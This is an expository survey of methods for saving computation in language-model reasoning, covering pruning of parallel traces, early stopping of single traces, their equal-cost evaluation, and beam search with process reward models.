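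This matters less to someone who only wants to know a prefix's value. Matteson found no sign that re-reading raises or lowers estimates on average. With only four continuations of each choice, the standard error of a credit can be as high as 0.35, so estimates made with different random seeds would differ a lot anyway.

The noise matters more when a researcher uses the estimates to pick out particular tokens. Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Of the tokens selected by either resuming or re-reading, 68% were selected by both, compared with 84% for two rounds of resuming. He eliminated the disagreement by using software that always adds numbers in the same order, which ran more slowly. Where that isn't practical, he and Zhang both recommend repeating identical runs to see how much the estimates change.

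## Abandoning some of many parallel traces

Completing a prefix dozens of times gives a rough estimate of its value, but an operator who wants to save computation needs a score that takes almost none. Such a score can make many mistakes and still be useful, as long as the traces it keeps give a better vote than the operator could otherwise have had with the same amount of computation.

### The equal-cost test

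*On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026) distinguishes between reducing a vote's compute by sampling fewer traces and reducing it by cutting some traces short. Sampling fewer traces requires no score, so it is the natural baseline for pruning. A pruning rule beats this baseline if its final answer is right more often than a majority vote among fewer complete traces that uses the same total compute. That total has to include the abandoned prefixes, any traces used for calibration, and the scoring.

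Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, started 64 traces per problem, paused them all at 2,048 tokens and finished only the 8 with the highest scores. Their smallest model, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged about 12,200 tokens per trace on AIME 2024. For traces of that length, the budget is:

| What the operator generates | Tokens |
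|---|---|
| 64 prefixes of 2,048 tokens | 131,000 |
| The rest of 8 traces, about 10,200 tokens each | 81,000 |
| Total with pruning | 212,000 |
| 17 complete traces | 208,000 |
| 64 complete traces | 782,000 |

Pruning saves 73% of the tokens needed to finish all 64 traces. But the operator could have completed about 17 traces with the tokens that pruning uses, and more than half of those tokens go to the 56 prefixes the operator discards. So pruning is worthwhile only if a vote over the 8 selected traces is more accurate than a vote over 17 traces completed without selection.

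Suppose a problem has two possible answers and each trace is correct 60% of the time. A vote among 17 traces is right 80% of the time. A vote among 8 selected traces, with ties broken by a coin toss, is right as often if each trace is correct about 65% of the time.

The comparison is different on a problem where each trace is correct only 40% of the time. A vote among 17 traces is right 20% of the time, but a vote among 8 traces picked at random is right 29% of the time, because a smaller vote is less likely to pick the more common wrong answer. Pruning with an uninformative score can therefore seem to help on hard problems, which is a reason to test random pruning as well.

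Pruning should also beat finishing a few samples and choosing among them, not just random pruning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a probe to prune short prefixes and did better than 95% of random prunings at the same budget. The gain over finishing three samples and using the same probe to choose one was 0.050, with an interval from −0.022 to 0.122. The gain over four finished samples was 0.033, and that interval also included zero. By one count, pruning also generated more tokens per question than finishing three samples did, 868 against 814.

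### Stopping when confidence drops

DeepConf's online version applies the lowest group confidence while the model is still writing. Fu and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Run 16 warm-up traces to the end and record the lowest group confidence of each.
2. Set a threshold that the top 10% of the warm-up traces would pass (DeepConf-low), or the top 90% (DeepConf-high).
3. Start new traces, and stop each one as soon as the average confidence in its current window falls below the threshold.
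4. Take a vote weighted by confidence, and stop sampling once one answer has at least 95% of the weight or the number of traces reaches a fixed limit.

DeepConf-low is strict, since only about two of the 16 warm-up traces would pass. As *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, a running minimum can never rise, so a trace that falls below the threshold cannot recover. Stopping it at once loses nothing if the rule would reject it anyway. But the rule also rejects a trace that would correct its mistake after a single low-confidence window.

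The results vary a lot between models and contests. The table shows five of the 23 combinations, all with a limit of 512 traces. HMMT is another student mathematics contest.

| Model and contest | Accuracy, vote of 512 | Accuracy, DeepConf-low | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 80.1% | 80.2% | 53% |
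| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 78.1% | 53% |

Much of the saving comes from the fourth step, the agreement rule, which an operator could add to an ordinary vote. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the full vote used 200 million tokens. DeepConf-low used 140 million without the agreement rule and 66 million with it. DeepConf-high used 194 million without the rule and 88 million with it, so its pruning alone saved only about 3%.

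On AIME 2024, DeepConf-low reached 92.5% accuracy with DeepSeek-8B, while majority voting with up to 512 traces never averaged more than 86.7%. Sampling fewer traces therefore could not have matched DeepConf-low, which was more accurate at equal token use, though a preference for shorter traces may explain its success. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and mathematics contest, however, DeepConf-low could not match the accuracy of majority voting with fewer tokens at any budget between 32 and 512 traces.

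Mallappa ran the equal-token test on the small model from the audit. For each problem, four warm-up traces ran to the end, while a detector monitored the other 12 and could stop any of them after its first 128 tokens. One detector was DeepConf's window average. Another, CUSUM, adds up evidence that confidence has stayed below its usual level and resets when confidence recovers. Stopped traces were excluded from the vote, but the tokens they had already written counted toward the total.

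| Share of the full cost, MATH500 | Sampling fewer traces | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| 70% | 90.8% | 89.4% |

On GSM8K, all the methods were within 0.6 percentage points of each other in accuracy when using between 40% and 70% of the full compute. The simulation favored the detectors because it tried many thresholds and kept the best accuracy at each compute level. Even so, the gap at half the compute was only about three problems out of 200.

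The two sets of results can both be right. Even perfect selection would have let Mallappa's model solve only one more problem on MATH500. DeepSeek-8B had more room for improvement on the contests, and its correct and incorrect traces may also differ more in confidence.

### Training a score on what happens next

Bi and colleagues' method, STOP, learns to predict prefix value from examples. To make the training data for each model, they sampled 32 traces per problem and dropped problems with fewer than 4 or more than 28 correct answers. They then cut traces at 2,048 tokens, had the model complete each prefix 32 times, and used the share of completions that were correct as the label. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this produced 23,264 labelled prefixes and took about 43 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

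To score the prefixes, the software appends a few special tokens to each one after the model has written it. The model processes these tokens using the key-value cache of the whole prefix and an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is active only for these tokens. A final layer turns the result into a score. The original weights stay fixed, so scoring doesn't change how the model reasons. It adds about 0.6% to the running time.

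The table gives the average accuracy of individual traces, before any vote.

| Model | AIME 2024, all 64 | AIME 2024, best 8 | GPQA-Diamond, all 64 | GPQA-Diamond, best 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters | 30.1% | 37.9% | 33.1% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion | 54.7% | 61.7% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek, 8 billion | 76.9% | 79.2% | 56.9% | 63.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.3% | 77.5% | 65.6% | 77.5% |

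Random pruning would leave the average unchanged, so these gains suggest STOP detects something useful after 2,048 tokens. On AIME 2024, the gains shrink from about 8 points for the smallest model to 2 for the two largest. The pattern doesn't hold on the science questions, where GPT-OSS-20B gains almost 12 points.

A higher average does not show whether 8 votes are more accurate than 17 for the same number of tokens. In a second experiment, Bi and colleagues kept half the traces, varied how many they started, and compared votes at the same total number of tokens. STOP beat unpruned voting on nearly all tasks. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 84% to nearly 90%, a gain of about two problems out of 30. Confidence-based pruning was less consistent. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did better than unpruned voting on AIME 2024 but worse on AIME 2025.

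They also entered a competition that gave each system one GPU and five hours for 50 problems. GPT-OSS-120B with tools scored 39 without pruning, 43 when it started 16 traces and finished 8, and 42 when it started 24 and finished 8. The fixed time limit makes this a practical version of the equal-compute test, but a difference of three or four problems could easily be partly luck.

### How many traces to keep

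Keeping few traces lets the operator start more of them, but leaves fewer votes and makes each scoring mistake more costly. Bi and colleagues fitted a formula for the best share to keep:

1/γ = 11,700 × C^0.46 × P^0.40 / L^4.55

Here γ is the share of traces to keep, C is the total budget, P is the prefix length, and L is the typical length of a complete trace. C, P and L are in units of 1,024 tokens.

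In their first example, the budget is 158 units, the prefix is 2 units (2,048 tokens), and a typical trace has 8,650 tokens, or about 8.45 units. Then:

- C^0.46 = 158^0.46 ≈ 10.27
- P^0.40 = 2^0.40 ≈ 1.32
- L^4.55 = 8.45^4.55 ≈ 16,460
- 1/γ ≈ 11,700 × 10.27 × 1.32 / 16,460 ≈ 9.63

The operator should keep about one trace in ten. Starting a trace uses 2,048 tokens and finishing it uses another 6,600, so the budget is enough to start about 59 traces and finish 6 of them. The same budget is enough for about 19 traces if all of them are finished.

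The operator should prune harder when the budget is larger or the prefix is longer. With a larger budget, enough traces survive for a vote even if the operator keeps a smaller share, and a longer prefix gives the scorer more to judge. Pruning should be gentler on longer tasks, because 2,048 tokens are then a smaller part of the derivation. In the second example, with traces of about 12,000 tokens, a prefix of 3 units and a budget of 275, the formula gives 1/γ ≈ 3.36, so the operator should keep about 30% of the traces.

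The effect of task length is suspiciously steep. Doubling L multiplies the recommended share by about 23. If we change only the trace length in the first example, from 8,650 to 20,000 tokens, the formula gives a share of 4.7, which is impossible because an operator can't keep more traces than were started. Bi and colleagues fitted the formula with one small model on AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond. With only two task lengths, the exponent on L also reflects every other difference between contest problems and multiple-choice science questions. The general directions of the effects seem sensible, but an operator with another model or task should test a few values of γ directly.

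### Pruning when memory runs out

STEP, from Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, prunes at a different moment, when GPU memory fills up. Parallel traces share this memory, and each trace's cache grows as the model writes. When no memory is left, the serving software normally makes some traces wait until others finish. STEP instead drops the trace with the lowest score and frees its memory.

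A two-layer network scores each trace. At each paragraph break, it takes the model's last hidden state and outputs a probability of success, and the trace's score is the average of these probabilities so far. When the remaining traces finish, their votes count in proportion to their scores. The training set for each model contained 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect traces from older HMMT problems.

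STEP labels every step in a training trace with the trace's final outcome, so lines 1 to 4 of the counting example would get a 1 in version A and a 0 in version B. A network trained on these labels can still, in principle, learn prefix value, as Subhnil and colleagues proved for an ideal probe. But the labels are noisy, so STEP needs many traces, whereas STOP uses many continuations.

Liang and colleagues ran 64 traces per problem with three models on six benchmarks. They report that their method raised accuracy by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points over majority voting and cut the average wait for an answer by 45% to 70%. Pruning probably does not explain the accuracy gains. In a separate comparison, they used the same scores to weight the votes of all 64 complete traces.

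| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | Weighted vote, no pruning | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, GPQA-Diamond | 68.1% | 69.2% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 75.8% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 67.1% | 68.5% | 68.2% |

STEP never did better than the weighted vote without pruning, and usually did slightly worse. The scores seem to improve the vote, while pruning saves time but loses a little of that improvement.

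The choice of which traces to drop contributes little to the speed gain. For DeepSeek-8B on HMMT 2025, full voting spent 1,526 seconds waiting for memory and 1,256 seconds generating text. STEP spent no time waiting and 1,024 seconds generating. Dropping random traces whenever memory filled up would also remove the wait, but Liang and colleagues don't compare STEP with any method that does this.

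The STEP experiments varied the number of traces between 16 and 64, which allows a comparison with votes over fewer traces at equal running time. STEP was more accurate in most settings. For Qwen3-4B on HMMT 2025, it reached 70% in about 40% of the time that majority voting took to reach 65%. An operator who cares about time has good reason to try STEP, but the experiments did not compare it with the same weighted vote over a smaller set of complete traces.

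### What a trained score may have learned

After the model writes "twice" in version B of the counting problem, token confidence is high again. A network trained on outcomes could still learn that subtracting a shared group twice often leads to a wrong count, because it has access to the steps of the derivation and is trained to predict whether the final count is correct.

Early confidence seems to be a poor basis for selecting traces. When Fu and colleagues kept only the 10% of traces with the highest confidence over the first tenth of the trace, average accuracy across 23 combinations of model and benchmark fell from 83.0% to 81.9%. Selecting on the last tenth raised it to 84.6%, but this requires generating every trace in full, so it saves no computation.

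Access to the hidden states isn't enough either. When Bi and colleagues removed the adapter from STOP and trained only a simple classifier, the selected traces on AIME 2024 were correct 31.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the full method in that test and 30.1% for unselected traces. STEP works with a simple network, perhaps because it often prunes much later, when the prefix determines more of the outcome.

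The training labels matter at least as much as the hidden states. Bi and colleagues also retrained a process reward model, which reads only the text, on STOP's labels. For the smallest model on AIME 2024, retraining raised the accuracy of the traces the reward model selected from 32.5% to 37.5%, close to STOP's 37.9%. STOP did better in most other comparisons and used far less compute, but much of what it detects must be visible in the text.

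Problem difficulty cannot explain gains in choosing among traces for one problem, because the traces all share it, but a network can still learn mainly to predict difficulty. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) achieved an AUROC of 0.881 when predicting, before a model had written any tokens, whether its first attempt at a programming task would pass.

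Trace length could still explain these results, because neither STOP's nor STEP's main comparisons include a rule based on length alone. Liang and colleagues also found that their score ranked partial traces on the same problem better than token confidence did, but they cut each trace at a percentage of its total steps, so the cutoff depended on the trace's final length.

Subtracting the tokens in the 64 prefixes from STOP's reported totals gives a rough estimate of how long its selected traces were. On AIME 2024, they were 3% to 11% shorter than average, depending on the model, so STOP is not simply finding the shortest traces. But the smallest model averaged 12,200 tokens per trace with a limit of 16,384, so many of its traces probably hit the limit before finishing. Avoiding some of those would raise accuracy without any judgment of the reasoning. A good test would be to start the same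 traces, accept the first few that finish, and check whether STOP is still more accurate when both methods use the same number of tokens.

### Removing traces that will agree

Another way to prune is to stop traces that are likely to repeat another trace's answer. Tu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeepPrune*, found that about 80% of pairs of traces for the same problem ended in the same answer. They trained a judge model with 4 billion parameters to predict from the openings of two traces whether their answers would match. The best version had an AUROC of 0.87. That figure pools pairs from different problems, so the judge may partly be recognising easy problems, on which nearly every pair agrees.

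DeepPrune uses these predictions to sort traces into groups. A new trace joins the group it matches best if the average predicted similarity is above 0.5, and otherwise starts its own. DeepPrune then finishes up to 20 traces from the largest group and votes among those. Finishing only one trace from each group would lose the count of how many traces support each answer. If five traces were heading for 47, 47, 47, 41 and 53, for example, the vote would be a three-way tie.

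Pruning used 52% to 92% fewer tokens than a vote of 512 traces. Accuracy rose from 80.0% to 90.0% for Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, stayed the same for DeepSeek-8B on both AIME contests, and fell from 66.2% to 63.1% for DeepSeek-8B on GPQA-Diamond. But a vote of 512 traces is an easy baseline to beat. DeepSeek-8B's pruned run on AIME 2025 used about as many tokens as 43 complete traces, and a vote among 43 might well have given the same answers. The token counts also leave out the compute needed to run the judge, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge.

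Abandoning traces can lower accuracy. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Slim-SC, an earlier method that drops traces with similar text, on six models with 32 traces per problem. Average accuracy on the two AIME contests fell from 75.0% to 70.3%, and for one model on AIME 2025 it fell from 73.3% to 50.0%. This may be because correct derivations resemble each other more than incorrect ones do, so dropping similar traces removes correct votes.

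Park and colleagues' own method keeps the votes of traces that finish early. At checkpoints set at fixed token counts, it records the answers of finished traces, then drops the unfinished traces with the most words such as "Wait" and "perhaps" per thousand characters. On average, only 3.1 of 32 traces are still running at the last checkpoint, but 19.7 vote in the end.

The result and the full 32-trace vote were both correct or both incorrect in 3,580 of 3,600 cases, and the result took about half the attention computation. Attention computation grows with the square of trace length, so cutting long traces reduces it more than it reduces other measures. Total computation fell by 28.8%.

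Park and colleagues compared their pruning method with sampling traces one at a time and stopping when they agree. Accuracy was nearly identical. On the AIME contests, pruning saved 57% of the attention computation and the agreement rule saved 45%, but on easier problems the agreement rule saved more. Unlike the agreement rule, pruning lets all the traces run in parallel. Its benefit may come mostly from dropping long traces, since any trace it drops has already run longer than the ones that finished.

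### How pruning goes wrong

A pruning rule can discard the only correct traces. If 3 of 64 traces are correct and the operator keeps 8 at random, the chance of keeping at least one correct trace is only 33%, so a rule needs useful information about the traces to do better. Losing all three may not change the result of a majority vote, which they would probably have lost anyway, but it matters if a program can check answers. In one test of DeepPrune with Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, Tu and colleagues kept one trace from each group of similar traces. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.63 to 0.5 reduced the share of problems with at least one correct trace among those kept from 96.7% to 70%. An operator can detect this failure by comparing that share with the share under random pruning.

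Long correct traces are also at risk, especially under a rule based on a running minimum. Mallappa tested the extreme case, a fixed token limit, which did far worse than sampling fewer traces because it removed long traces that would have added correct votes. Average accuracy can hide this problem if most questions are easy. Evaluators can detect it by letting a random sample of the traces marked for stopping run to the end, then checking how many were correct and how long they were.

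Pruning can also make the votes agree more without making them more accurate. Suppose that out of 100 traces, 45 would give the correct answer, 47, while 35 would give 41 and the rest would be scattered. If the model is more confident in its mistake, a confidence rule might keep 9 of the first group, 21 of the second and 1 other. The leading answer's share then rises from 45% to 68%, but that answer is now 41. Fu and colleagues attribute DeepConf's losses to cases like this, where confidence concentrates on an incorrect answer. The agreement rule adds to the problem by ending sampling before other traces can outvote the wrong answer. Agreement among the surviving traces is therefore a bad measure of whether pruning works, and an operator needs some problems with known answers to test it.

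## Stopping a single trace and taking its current answer

A pruning rule compares traces with one another, so it requires estimating which ones are likely to end in a correct answer. An operator with a single trace has to decide whether to take the model's current answer or let it continue. This requires comparing the probability that the current answer is correct (current-answer accuracy) with the probability that continuing from the same prefix leads to a correct answer (prefix value). Stopping makes a correct answer more likely only if current-answer accuracy is higher.

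In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correct. If the operator stops them now, the model answers correctly 75% of the time on one trace and 25% of the time on the other. Stopping therefore raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first trace and lowers it by 25 on the second, but a pruning rule based on exact prefix values would rank the two equally.

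### What the gap measures

When a trace ends, its current answer is its final answer, so the two numbers agree. Before that they can differ. Since prefix value does not change on average, changes in current-answer accuracy have to close the gap:

gain from stopping now = current-answer accuracy − prefix value = expected fall in current-answer accuracy between now and the end

In the trace whose current answer is right 75% of the time, that accuracy has to fall by 25 points on average before the end. So a stopping rule can raise accuracy only by stopping where further reasoning would, on balance, make the answer worse.

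Even a perfect forecast of how a trace will end doesn't tell an operator when to stop it, because the decision also depends on how good the current answer is. Zhou and colleagues construct two traces whose prefix values match at every step, although the gain from stopping is positive in one and negative in the other. Many process reward models learn from the share of continuations that end correct, so they estimate prefix value but not the value of the current answer.

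### How often continuing loses a correct answer

To measure the gap, Zhou and colleagues ran the small DeepSeek model from Mallappa's audit on MATH500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. At checkpoints every 512 tokens, they copied the trace, closed the reasoning in the copy and had the model answer. In 379 traces, the model gave a correct answer at a checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens. They used the first such checkpoint in each trace, whether or not the trace later ended correct, because picking only traces that went wrong would exaggerate the danger of continuing.

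They then sampled four new continuations from each of the 379 points. Stopping would have given the right answer every time, while continuing gave it 96.4% of the time, a loss of 3.6 percentage points (interval 2.2 to 5.2).

The losses were concentrated at a few points. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the points, and two or more lost it at only 13. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, 47.9% of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98.0% at the rest. In a separate run with eight new traces for each of 367 problems, 3.4% of traces had a correct answer early but ended with a wrong one, and ten problems accounted for 40% of these traces. A rule for stopping at the right moments would mostly have to identify these few problems.

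Traces that switch from a correct answer to a wrong one often switch back. In the main run on the harder MATH500 problems, 10.9% of traces made such a switch at some checkpoint, but most of them were correct again by the end.

The experiment described earlier, in which Zhou and colleagues inserted a false claim about the answer, is an extreme case. When the model had to answer right after the claim, it gave the planted answer 64.4% of the time, but only 5.0% of continued traces ended in that answer. Stopping at that point would have lowered accuracy by about 61 percentage points. A vaguer claim, that an earlier step contained a mistake, did much less damage, and 91.7% of immediate answers were still correct.

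### Why accuracy seems to fall with more reasoning

Many published curves show accuracy falling as reasoning gets longer, even though continuing rarely loses a correct answer. The usual curve can fall this way because it averages the current answers of only the traces still running at each token count, and traces leave the average as they finish. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer, so accuracy is 75%. If two of the correct traces finish, accuracy among the remaining two is 50%, although no answer has changed.

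Zhou and colleagues split the change between two token counts exactly:

change in the curve = change in the answers of traces still running at the later count + change in which traces are running

The table adds up these changes from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, in percentage points. The last row instead covers 4,096 to 16,384 tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Change in the curve | From changed answers | From changed membership |
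|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion parameters, MATH500 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek, 7 billion, MATH500 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek, 8 billion, MATH500 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, MATH500 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| DeepSeek, 1.5 billion, MATH500, longer limit | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

In every row, the answers of the continuing traces improved on average, but the curve was lowered because traces that had finished, mostly with correct answers, were no longer counted. Some continuing traces lost correct answers, but more gained them. For the longer limit, the interval for the net improvement runs from −4.4 to +21.8, so a small decline is possible.

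Plots of final accuracy against trace length have a similar problem. For the smallest DeepSeek model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for each additional 512 tokens across all traces, but by only 2.4 points among traces that ended on their own. The drop was steeper across all traces because the longest group consisted largely of traces that had hit the token limit.

### How much a perfect rule could gain

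Zhou and colleagues also simulated an oracle, a rule that uses the correct answer to stop each trace at the first checkpoint that matches it. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7-billion-parameter one. With 110 and 80 test traces, these gains of 1.8 and 2.5 points each amount to two traces, and both intervals start at zero. The larger benefit was in computation, since the oracle used 39% fewer tokens.

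Real stopping rules did worse, and none of the 44 versions tested on the smaller model or the 21 on the larger raised accuracy while using fewer tokens. Stopping when two checkpoints in a row gave the same answer cut the smaller model's average from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but accuracy fell to 65.5%. Zhou and colleagues' own alarm did no better than cutting every trace at a fixed length.

These replays put some of the rules at a disadvantage. The checkpoints were 512 tokens apart, roughly ten times the length of a reasoning step, and two published rules never triggered at their original settings. The replays left out rules based on confidence because the researchers had not saved the token probabilities.

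### Stopping on confidence

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, tested a confidence rule called CoDE-Stop. Each time the model writes "Wait", the software prompts it for an answer and averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This average is the confidence cᵢ at step i. The software stops the trace for either of two reasons:

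- Confidence is high enough. The threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first two steps and then stays there.
- Too many steps have been unstable. A step counts as unstable if 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is below 0.55, which extends the latest change in confidence one step further. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 counts, since 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, but a steady 0.6 does not.

Each unstable step adds 1 + log(T/Tᵢ) to a running score, where Tᵢ is the step's position in tokens and T is the trace's current length, so earlier steps count more. The trace stops when the score reaches a limit tuned for the model and scaled to the benchmark.

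Averaged over four benchmarks, CoDE-Stop used 19% to 43% fewer tokens than full traces, even with the trial answers counted, but it was less accurate on all four models. Accuracy fell from 78.4% to 76.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 83.3% to 78.1% for Qwen3-14B. Much of the saving comes from the confidence threshold. Compared with DEER, an earlier rule with a fixed threshold and no instability score, CoDE-Stop saved only a further 4% to 8% of tokens and was 0.5 to 1.5 points less accurate.

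Hosseini and colleagues give early steps more weight because average confidence separates correct from incorrect traces best near the start, and the curves later converge. But they don't report following a fixed group of traces. In their AIME example, correct traces averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. If the correct traces that become confident quickly also finish quickly, the late average for correct traces includes only the longer, less confident ones, and the curves would converge even if no trace's confidence changed. The early gap may also partly reflect easy problems, since the curves combine all problems in a benchmark.

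In a direct comparison of different weights, favouring early steps gave the best trade-off and favouring late steps gave the worst. However, this result is confounded with trace length. If every step is unstable and the steps are evenly spaced, the early-weighted score grows from about 18 after 10 steps to 197 after 100, while the late-weighted score grows only from 2.1 to 3.2. Reversing the weights therefore also removes nearly all the information about length. Adding a 40-step limit to DEER shortened incorrect traces. CoDE-Stop shortened them further at the same accuracy, but 40 was the only limit in the comparison.

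An unstable trace can also have a correct current answer. In one unproductive trace, a model looks for the largest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. It repeats 5694 more than 200 times before hitting the limit of 32,768 tokens. That number is correct, so stopping the loop would have saved most of those tokens and probably still produced the right answer.

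### Stopping on the type of step

Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, use the text alone, without confidence. A small classifier labels each paragraph as constructive (restating the problem or recalling a definition), evaluative (verifying or concluding) or neither. The software then computes

R = constructive steps so far / (constructive + evaluative steps so far)

and stops the trace when R stays below a threshold for five steps in a row. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, six constructive and four evaluative steps give exactly 0.6, and one more evaluative step takes R to 0.55 and starts the count.

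The idea comes from curves in which R drops sharply just after the model first reaches the correct answer. Belkhiter and colleagues align the traces at that moment, so mostly the same traces contribute just before and just after it, and a change in which traces contribute is unlikely to explain the drop. The set of traces does change further from that moment, because a trace in which the model reaches the answer near the end has no later steps to contribute.

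The bigger limitation is that the curves include only traces that end with a correct answer, and finding the moment of alignment requires the answer key. A model can also start checking a wrong answer. On the hardest MATH problems, correct traces averaged about 24 evaluative steps and incorrect ones about 23. The drop in R also doesn't mean that the answer has settled. Even in these successful traces, current-answer accuracy fell after the first correct answer because models abandoned that answer and returned to it later.

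At moderate thresholds the method often saves 20% to 50% of tokens, but a prompt asking the model to be brief and avoid excessive checking can do as well or better. The table compares the two.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, full traces | Prompt: tokens saved, accuracy | TRACES: tokens saved, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B, MATH500 | 92.3% | 21%, 93.3% | 22%, 86.5% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 95.4% | 35%, 95.5% | 34%, 87.8% |
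| GPT-OSS-120B, BeyondAIME | 42.0% | 30%, 45.0% | 20%, 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GSM8K | 82.9% | 45%, 77.1% | 43%, 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-14B, GPQA-Diamond | 60.3% | 32%, 57.7% | 35%, 60.3% |

The prompt was clearly better on the competition problems, and TRACES was better on the grade-school problems and science questions. Fixed token limits, set in proportion to each model's average length on a benchmark, closely matched TRACES and sometimes beat it by 2 to 4 points. Running the classifier also slowed generation, so TRACES has to cut roughly 8% to 15% of the tokens before it saves any time.

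### What to measure before adopting a rule

An operator should first measure the gap on problems like the ones the model will face. To do this, the operator asks for an answer at fixed token counts, samples several continuations from the same prefixes, and subtracts the share of continuations that end correct from the share of immediate answers that are correct. The operator must not choose prefixes based on how their traces ended. Using several traces per problem will show whether a few problems cause most of the losses. The spacing of the checks should stay fixed, because closer checks catch more short-lived correct answers. In one set of 240 traces, Zhou and colleagues found 5 that lost an early correct answer when they checked every 512 tokens and 7 when they checked every 256.

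If the gap is rarely positive, no stopping rule can raise accuracy much, and the case for one rests on cost. Zhou and colleagues include cost by writing the value of continuing as

prefix value − current-answer accuracy − λ × expected further tokens

where λ is the price of a token, as a fraction of what a correct answer is worth. Stopping is clearly right when the first two terms are equal, as when a finished solution is getting an optional check or a hopeless trace is going in circles. Otherwise it depends on how many tokens each additional correct answer takes. If 3,000 more tokens raise accuracy from 80% to 82%, an additional correct answer costs 150,000 tokens.

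The same calculation works for the published results. The last column gives the average computation used per correct answer when every trace runs to its end.

| Rule, model and benchmark | Tokens saved per question | Accuracy lost | Tokens saved per correct answer lost | Tokens per correct answer, full traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDE-Stop, Qwen3-4B, four benchmarks | 2,384 | 1.5 points | 159,000 | 10,600 |
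| CoDE-Stop, Qwen3-14B, four benchmarks | 3,245 | 5.2 points | 62,000 | 9,000 |
| TRACES, QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 806 | 1.7 points | 47,000 | 2,200 |
| TRACES, DeepSeek-14B, AIME | 2,572 | 6.6 points | 39,000 | 27,000 |
| TRACES, Qwen3-8B, BeyondAIME | 3,890 | 14 points | 28,000 | 47,000 |

An operator with more questions than computing power can spend the saved tokens on other questions of the same kind. In the first three rows, this yields many more correct answers than stopping loses. In the AIME row, the gain and loss are close, and the loss is only four problems out of 60. On BeyondAIME, stopping loses one correct answer for every 28,000 tokens it saves, but getting a correct answer on a new question takes about 47,000, so the operator should let those traces run.

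## Choosing each step with a scorer during search

Pruning and early answering leave the model to write its own steps and only decide whether it should go on. Step-level search has more influence, because it chooses among alternative next steps while the reasoning is still being written. The most common form is beam search:

1. Start with a small number of prefixes, called the beam width.
2. Have the model write several possible next steps for each prefix, usually a paragraph each.
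3. Score every extended prefix.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prefixes, up to the beam width, and go back to step 2 until the traces end.

With a width of 4 and four continuations per prefix, the search keeps 4 of 16 candidates at every step. The scorer is usually a process reward model (PRM). The main alternative, best-of-N, uses the same scorer once, after the model has written N complete traces, and the operator returns the highest-scoring one.

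After line 4 of the counting problem, some candidates would subtract the shared numbers once and others twice. A good scorer would immediately drop those that subtract twice and use the remaining computation on the rest, whereas voting requires completing both kinds.

### Many selections in a row

A ten-step derivation in a beam search has to survive ten selections, rather than the one it would face if an operator pruned traces at a single point. If the right path survives each selection with probability 0.9, it survives all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To survive all ten 90% of the time, it needs a probability of about 0.99 at each step.

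*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. A prefix is viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer, and the paper shows that the risk of losing every viable prefix compounds from step to step. A wider beam helps because a search that keeps four prefixes loses the right path only when four bad candidates outscore every viable one. The argument assumes that a lost path cannot be recovered, but models sometimes repair their mistakes, so the 35% figure is too pessimistic for a model that often does.

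Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* how much worse a scorer can do when it has to choose every step. They used several scorers for both best-of-N and beam search on MATH500, with Qwen3-1.7B generating the reasoning. A single sample from that model was correct 65.8% of the time.

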